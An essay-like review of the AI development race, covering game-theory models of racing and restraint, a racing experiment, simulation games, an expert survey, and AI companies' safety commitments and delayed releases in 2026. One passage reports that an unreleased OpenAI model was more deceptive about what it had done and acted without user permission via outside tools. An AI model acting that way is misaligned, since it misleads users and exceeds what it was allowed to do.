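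Suppose that joining raises the risk to 15%, perhaps because two labs in a race both cut their testing. Joining yields 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −107.5, so abstaining is better. The lab should abstain if joining would raise the total risk above about 14.3%. If the loss from a disaster were 10,000, that limit would fall to about 10.4%. A larger disaster therefore deters a lab that believes its own entry adds to the danger.

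The marginal risk is zero in the first case and five percentage points in the second. "Someone else would do it anyway" is a good argument only if the marginal risk is small, and a lab can't show that just by pointing out that it has competitors.

A lab's best choice also depends on what its rival intends to do, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries. If the rival abstains, racing yields −10 and abstaining yields 0. When a second racer adds no risk, there are therefore two equilibria, one in which both labs race and one in which neither does. This is a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the prize is 200, because racing alone then yields 80.

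The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) rejects a common description of the race. The distinction matters in practice because a lab that is sure its rival will abstain has reason to abstain too in a coordination game, but would take advantage of the rival in a prisoner's dilemma. Assurances are therefore not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, and some penalty or binding rule is necessary.

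Marginal risk can even be negative, at least in the eyes of the labs racing. If a lab believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂, going first has an extra value of D(π₁ − π₂), where D is the loss from a disaster. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If D is 1,000, a lab that rates itself 95% safe and its rival 90% safe gets a premium of 50, more than enough to justify deploying a worthless product. Fear of a disaster then speeds up the race. Two labs can both reason this way, although at most one can be right that it is the safer.

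Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make players raise their estimate of D. That contradicts Shah's 2019 expectation that small failures would make developers careful. But a limited disaster might also convince each lab that its rival will stop, or that its own system is more dangerous than it thought, and either belief would stop D from cancelling out.

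Tan proposes two remedies, both of which change the payoffs. The first is to make a company post a deposit before it deploys, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to align private decisions with the two players' joint interests. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if D is the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help. The second remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers used above for the suicide region, the loser would have to receive about 48% of it.

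### Adding companies, or slowing one down

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical market size, companies in the model race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda gives the reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. A disaster would affect companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

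A company can sometimes improve the outcome on its own by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach. Its rivals then have less to fear from being careful, so they slow down too, which can leave every company better off. The commitment has to be credible because a company that only promised to slow down could gain by breaking its promise once its rivals had slowed.

According to UChicago Harris, this may explain why some executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. A rule that binds everyone would free them from the pressure to sacrifice safety. This behaviour fits the model, but it would also fit an executive who wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up for it.

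*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a hypothetical period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. In the main scenario, three competing labs spend 50%, get through this period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint profits, they would spend 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk.

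If one lab adopts that slow pace alone, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. The rivals also show restraint, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but less than the first lab. Gan also finds that rivals may respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. With three labs, this happens if the prize for leading the market is worth less than three times what each lab would keep without it.

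Two incentives make the labs in this model go too fast. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning the prize at the others' expense, and it bears only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them. Each incentive multiplies the effect of the other. Without the contest for the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, even if each lab still counted only its own share of the danger. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%.

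Gan's results also suggest a problem with policies that require more safety work but don't regulate speed. If all three labs had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they would feel safer going faster and would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall, but only to about 54%. The same safety requirement combined with a common rule on speed would reduce it to about 4%.

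Competition can slow companies down as well as hurry them. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a company may delay entering a market to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself. They also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike.

### When companies can watch and respond

In the models so far, players choose once or keep a constant pace, but real companies can watch one another and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without government intervention. The paper was published in September, the month Amodei called for pacing.

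In one model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more capable company sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g, more slowly than a racing company's capability.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a month means about an 11% chance of disaster over a year. The hazard rate may jump when the frontier crosses the threshold, and it stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the danger at once, because the existing AI systems remain hazardous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies'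 profits.

Before a disaster, a company's profits are proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and the rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β, so both companies earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard rate at which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to the companies as it is under the real, changing hazard. The companies' behaviour depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

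| Effective hazard | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no way to sustain joint pacing along the threshold |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a race whatever the circumstances |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that each company gets when both race instead of keeping to the threshold. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the companies prefer a race even to perfectly safe cooperation. Such a race could still be terrible for everyone else, because the companies in this model count only their own profits.

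The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival will race regardless. By slowing down to the speed of the threshold, the leader keeps both companies safe until the rival catches up, but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Above this cutoff, the period of safety is worth the lost growth. Once the two are level, the rival sets the frontier alone, so the former leader is in the position Tan describes, where its own restraint has no effect on the danger.

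Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If the companies start level at the threshold, each gets 0.40 from pacing forever and about 0.345 from racing forever, measured against its initial rate of profit, so both would prefer pacing. But a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it does better to race at once.

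Under the strategy that sustains pacing, the company behind races until it catches up, which adds no danger because it doesn't set the frontier. The leader lets it catch up, and then they advance together at the speed of the threshold. If the frontier is moderately above the threshold, they pause first. If it is too far above, they keep racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. Companies that wait too long to start pacing may therefore no longer find it worthwhile.

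Higher hazard, faster progress in safety and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety progress helps because companies that keep to the threshold can grow faster, and so gain less by racing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance.

### Hidden capabilities

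AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it brings profits and danger. A company that breaks an understanding to limit the pace of development can race unseen for the length of the lag, and its rival then responds too late to catch up.

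Pacing fails at any lag when the effective hazard is low, and can last at any lag when it is high. At intermediate levels, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. For example, suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers are as before. Pacing is still worth 0.40, while cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and almost 0.417 if the lag is very long. Cheating becomes the better choice when the lag exceeds about 0.6 units of time.

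Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having evaluators such as METR work inside them. This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, but players can do different things with it in the two models. In the earlier model, a team learns how close its rivals are and then makes one irrevocable choice, so the information can only make it more or less desperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can change course, so information lets each of them hold back on condition that the other does.

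Tan expects monitoring to make a race safer at some times and more dangerous at others. A leader that can see its rival is years from AGI has time to be careful. But when one player is close to deploying, a rival that can see this knows it is about to lose everything, which could provoke it to launch an unsafe system first.

### When restraint serves self-interest

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, reaches a more hopeful result than Tan. In Tan's summary, their race between two equal players is a prisoner's dilemma as long as the advantage of being first outweighs the harm from misaligned AGI. Once the harm is larger, it becomes a coordination game in which mutual restraint is stable. Tan attributes the difference in results to timing, because Abraham and colleagues' players have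 not started racing and can still choose whether to cooperate, whereas Tan's players are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also finds that including cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before a moratorium on superintelligence served a country's own interests. Each of two states chooses either to race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which the model treats as completely safe. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, which is set to 1. The states may differ in capability, and an uncertainty parameter, σ, determines how reliably the more capable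 state wins.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas imply that pausing is better if C is above about 1.6 when the other state pauses, but only if C is above about 8.9 when the other state races. Between these values, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. With more uncertainty (σ = 0.2), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to secure a win.

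By this measure, a government that considers human extinction a hundred times as bad as winning is good should pause whatever its rival does. But inequality between the states can undermine a moratorium. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, σ is 0.1 and C is 2. The leader would pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The weaker state would race, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake.

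The model makes pausing attractive by assuming that states that pause keep their chance of building superintelligence later, with no risk and no loss from the delay. Real governments might dispute this. A moratorium would be worth less if alignment turned out to be unsolvable, or if one side expected the other to cheat during the pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the international summits of 2023 and 2024. These are some evidence of public and official concern, but they don't show what value of C a government would act on.

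### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in how far one player's restraint reduces the danger and whether others can respond to it.

| Model | What restraint by one player does to the danger | Whether rivals can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Reduces it if the careful team still wins | No, each team chooses once |
| Tan | Nothing, because the rival deploys just as unsafely | No, the rival is already about to deploy |
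| Gan | Reduces the part that comes from that lab | Partly, by choosing a different constant pace |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Reduces it if the player is ahead, but not if a racing rival is level or ahead | Yes, at any time or after a lag |
| Roussel and colleagues | Removes it if the pausing state wins | No, each state chooses once |

The models also make different assumptions about what a player loses in a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, dying is no worse than losing when enmity is at its maximum. Roussel and colleagues let a catastrophe be many times worse than losing. Tan lets it be arbitrarily bad, but this makes no difference when restraint cannot prevent the catastrophe.

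All the arguments for delay depend on safety improving in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, if safety research taught people nothing, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a rule shared by all the labs would not slow them. This is a mathematical version of Carlsmith's point that extra time helps only if someone uses it.

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine which of these results holds. Gan's 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. When Gan lowers the 75% to 25%, the average share of the excess risk due to the contest for the prize falls from 65% to 44%, so the relative importance of the two incentives depends on an unknown number. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of researchers. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the hazard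 rate or say how companies could locate the safety threshold, and current alignment tests cannot locate it.

The models show that competition can be enough to produce a dangerous race between players who are neither malicious nor mistaken about the risk. But most of them assume identical players who respond only to payoffs, so they can't show how much an unusually reckless or cautious executive matters, or whether competition explains the danger better than the choices of particular people do. Where racing and restraint are both equilibria, the outcome also depends on what the people in charge expect of one another and on whether they respond to incentives as the modeled players do. Experiments can test how people respond to those incentives.

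## Do people take more risks when they compete?

In many experiments people take bigger risks when they compete, but the effect depends on the rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. Participants often took bigger risks if doing so could improve their rank, if they were unlikely to win otherwise, or if the winner took more of the prize. Gender and participants' results in previous contests also affected how much risk they took.

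A contest can make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose a player is 10 points behind with one turn left, and the leader has finished. The player can take a certain 8 points or a 20% chance of 20 points. The certain option gives twice as many points on average, so a player who earns money for every point should take it. If only the winner earns anything, the player should gamble, because 8 points would still leave them behind.

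Few of these experiments resembled a technology race, in which each shortcut speeds up the competitor who takes it and adds to a danger that builds over time. Fernández Domingos and Han designed theirs to have both features.

### The rules of the race

The study recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant represented a company racing another participant's company to "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI.

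In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice:

- Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.
- The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied shared the prize.
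- The winner, or each player in a tie, might then suffer a "setback" and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the following average earnings for players who never change their choice.

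| One player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a 10% risk, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. Playing Unsafe was therefore a sensible response to a small risk in this group. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, as in the coordination games described earlier.

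Players could also adapt to each other. A player who chose Unsafe once and Safe from then on would beat an always-Safe rival by half a step, at little risk. Among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, the only equilibrium at 90% is for both players to start Safe and then copy the other's last move. Against an Unsafe rival, this leaves a player half a step behind, which is safer than winning because a setback can't happen there.

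### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would influence their choices.

The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers had first asked each person to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Their choice did not predict how they raced.

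The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the averages are clear.) The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it disappears in a regression that accounts for sex, age, nationality, attitude to risk and the pairing of players. South Africans also made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group, and the 10% group played months later.

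Even if the difference is real, it is small given how much the incentives changed. Players who maximised their earnings would have played Unsafe almost constantly at 10% and never at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, and it fitted the data best when payoffs had only a weak influence on behaviour. The players may have relied more on habit or rough impressions than on calculation, which is a reason to be cautious about race models that assume precise calculation.

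### Responding to the rival

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, made by 338 people in 172 pairs. Their main findings come from this exploratory analysis and need confirmation in a new experiment, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance.

Most clearly, people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In a regression that includes both players' previous moves, the race position and the first-round choice, the coefficient for an opponent's Unsafe move is 0.83, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 70% of the time. In a fuller regression that lets the effects of these factors depend on one another, the coefficient is 0.61 for a player who had just chosen Safe, which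 multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

The effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. The registered analysis used a different regression, which gives each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, and there the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating any of these associations as proof of cause, since every move depends on the whole history of the race. People also often copy one another in repeated games that involve no race.

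The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.30). This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the coefficients imply that the player is slightly more likely to choose Unsafe when ahead, perhaps because players who gained the lead by taking risks saw no reason to stop.

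People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, with about 34% higher odds (coefficient 0.29). Controlling for recent moves and race position reduces this to about 24% (0.22), which is only marginally significant.

### What the race leaves out

The experiment can't show whether competition itself made people take risks, because everyone competed under the same rules. Testing that would require a control group that faced the same choices without a rival. The earlier contests are therefore better evidence here, even though they resemble AI development less.

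The risk also fell only on the winner, who could lose at most a few pounds from a setback, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the losers of the race and people who never entered it. The results of the race models depend heavily on whether one player's restraint reduces a danger that everyone shares, which no player in this experiment had to consider. People might be more careful when others would suffer, or less careful when they bear only a small part of the harm.

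The participants were not AI developers either. Their average age was 28, they played for about nine rounds, and they had no colleagues, regulators or reputation to think about. Someone who gambles with a £2 prize might behave very differently when lives are at stake. But real executives also face much stronger pressures than the players did, such as investors who want results.

### Why the first move matters to both sides

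The first-round choices support those who emphasise decisions in the dispute over whether catastrophe would be chosen. Nobody could yet be reacting to an opponent's move or trying to catch up, but people in the same position still chose differently. Some may have expected their rival to choose Unsafe and others may simply have liked speed, but nothing had yet happened in the race to force their choice.

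From the second round on, each player's situation included the other's earlier moves, which supports those who emphasise competition. Players choose their opening moves freely, but those moves put pressure on the other player, so early decisions shape the situation that influences later behaviour.

An early decision matters for longer when players copy each other more closely. Suppose each player chooses Unsafe 70% of the time after the other player chooses Unsafe and 50% of the time after the other chooses Safe, roughly as the simpler regression implies. If one player opens with Unsafe instead of Safe, the rival becomes 20 percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe in round two. The first player then becomes 4 points more likely to choose Unsafe in round three, and the rival less than 1 point more likely in round four. The first move's influence therefore fades within a few rounds, though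 it would never fade if both players copied exactly.

The effects of early decisions may last longer in real AI development than they did in this game. A company that releases a product or builds a data centre changes its rivals' situation for years, and once it has shown them that a fast approach works, it can't take that knowledge back.

### When experts play the race

In simulation games, people who know the subject act out an AI race. In one, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

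RAND runs two-hour exercises about crises that AGI might cause. It held 52 of them in about a year, using nine scenarios, according to Girven. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which players advise the US president. The players learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI, and asks for government support.

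Players facing the same crisis recommended different responses. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

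These exercises are weak evidence of how often governments would race. The organisers wrote the crisis, and in Intelligence Rising a moderator also judged the consequences. Nobody suffered for a bad decision, and no comparison group faced a calmer scenario. The exercises are more useful for showing that people in an AI race have to estimate the payoffs themselves. Players had to judge whether the company's claim was true, how long an advantage would last and how dangerous AGI was, and they based their recommendations on those judgements. The pressure to compete was strongest for players who already believed that coming second would be disastrous.

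### What experts think about competition

A Delphi study collects expert opinions over several rounds. Between rounds, participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their minds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years, and each expert covered only the areas they knew. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

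One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average if organisations and governments carried on as usual. This put it at the top of the list, level with both dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%.

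These numbers are the opinions of experts who volunteered for a survey about AI risk, and they may be more worried than their colleagues. Only 68 of them claimed expertise in competition, and only nine said they worked at frontier developers. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so 16.6% is not the chance that people lose control of AI. The experts were given a definition in which racing makes unsafe releases more likely. They rated how much harm this would do, but the study didn't test whether they agreed that it happens.

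When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel to name their three greatest concerns, competition was not among the five most common answers. The experts also thought practical, cost-effective measures could reduce the chance of competition causing a catastrophe to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The drop may be large partly because the starting estimate was high.

The experts held developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks. They did not think pressure excused the developers. But they disagreed about how companies would behave. One expected market forces to make companies release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. Another thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics",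 such as setting up a jointly owned insurer through which developers would police one another, but was less sure that anything similar would work between countries.

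## What have AI companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

Players in the experiments and simulation games risked a few pounds or nothing. AI companies have faced similar choices with billions of dollars at stake, so their record is a rough test of whether competition or choice decides what happens. If competition decides, companies would choose speed over safety whenever caution would put them behind competitors. If choices matter, companies under similar pressure would sometimes act differently, as would the same company at different times.

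Up to December 2026, AI companies tended to loosen their long-term promises when competitors might get ahead, but they held back individual models several times.

### Safety-minded companies that joined the race

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough, and OpenAI has kept competing.

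Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded the rival company Anthropic in 2021. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that refusing to build AI either withholds its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian states, but that rushing to build it is reckless. Anthropic's answer was a "race to the top", in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and so gives its rivals a reason to copy its safety practices.

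Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says usually makes those companies much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Critics see this as the main problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's approach leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate.

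Anthropic trained a version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" was now smaller. Anthropic chose to wait when it could have released a chatbot first, but this delayed the chatbot boom by several months at most.

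### Promises that depend on rivals

From 2023, frontier developers published policies on the safeguards they would need before building or releasing more capable models, and some of these policies included a promise to stop. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces an August 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted three of these promises and asked the companies to pause. Anthropic committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk nobody could mitigate. OpenAI said the same year that it would "halt further development" of systems with critical capabilities until strong safeguards were in place.

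But several policies had exceptions for competition. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

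These exceptions apply the marginal-risk argument from the race models, but they also let the least careful company lower everyone's standards. Suppose five companies each promise to keep a safeguard unless a competitor drops it. Once one company drops it, the other four can follow without breaking their promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a conditional strategy sustains restraint because a company that cheats gains little once its rival responds. A company's threat to lower its own safeguards could deter cheating in the same way, but only if the cheater would lose more from the response than it gained by going first.

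In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. In the new version of its policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It kept a narrower promise to delay development if the risk was serious and Anthropic had a significant lead.

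This is the clearest case of a company yielding to competition, and Anthropic openly gave competition as the reason. Anthropic now promises to hold back only when it can do so without falling behind, an approach Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Whether the change made the world more dangerous depends on what rivals would have done if Anthropic had paused. In Gan's model, they would have partly slowed down in response. Anthropic assumed they would not slow down enough, and nobody has tested that assumption.

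### Models that companies held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security holes that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Withholding the model meant giving up sales, but it also advertised what the company's models could do. By the summer, customers were using the next generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

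The US government then imposed some restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls, before restoring access. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. OpenAI delayed the full release and divided the model into restricted tiers. These cases reveal little about what either company would have done without government intervention, but they show that companies can survive a delay of several weeks.

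OpenAI's next delay was its own decision. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had strong safeguards. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported the same day that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

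The extra safety measures required more computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If that applied to all of a company's research, work that used to take ten months would take twelve on the same chips, and a rival without such monitoring would gain two months.

GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September. OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise, since it had paused, added safeguards and then gone ahead. But OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were strong enough, while it was rewriting the policy that defined the standard.

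Less than three weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than the previous version about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to act without the user's permission, sometimes by using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

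This is close to what Shah predicted in 2019, that a company would find a fault in testing and hold the model back. The delay also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because it missed its planned October launch while Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models on 13 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*.

| What was held back | Who decided | Known cost | What followed |
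|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude, 2022 | Anthropic | ChatGPT reached the public first | Claude went on sale in March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic | Lost sales, amount unknown | Customers were using Mythos 5 by the summer |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | US government | Several weeks' suspension for Anthropic, a staggered launch for OpenAI | Anthropic restored access; OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in tiers |
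| Frontier training, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Lost training time, plus about 20% more computing for monitoring | GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | A missed October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

The two OpenAI decisions had different effects on capabilities. Pausing training slows capability growth, at least within one company. Cancelling a release protects the public from one faulty model, but the company can keep using what it learned from building that model. OpenAI told Zeff that it would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

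### From a staff letter to a call to slow down

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed measures milder than a slowdown. Outside experts would test every frontier model, and the government could block dangerous ones, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary "relatively soon", but did not want to get ahead of the evidence. That month, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

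In late July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement on automated AI research that Clark and other senior figures signed. Its more than 1,100 signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They wanted the tools for pacing to be ready but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

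In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes an early count of signatures by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. SpaceX's AI division was notably absent. The differences suggest that companies in the same race have different cultures, though signing carried little risk once an employer had endorsed the letter, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did. Altman said OpenAI had also helped shape the wording.

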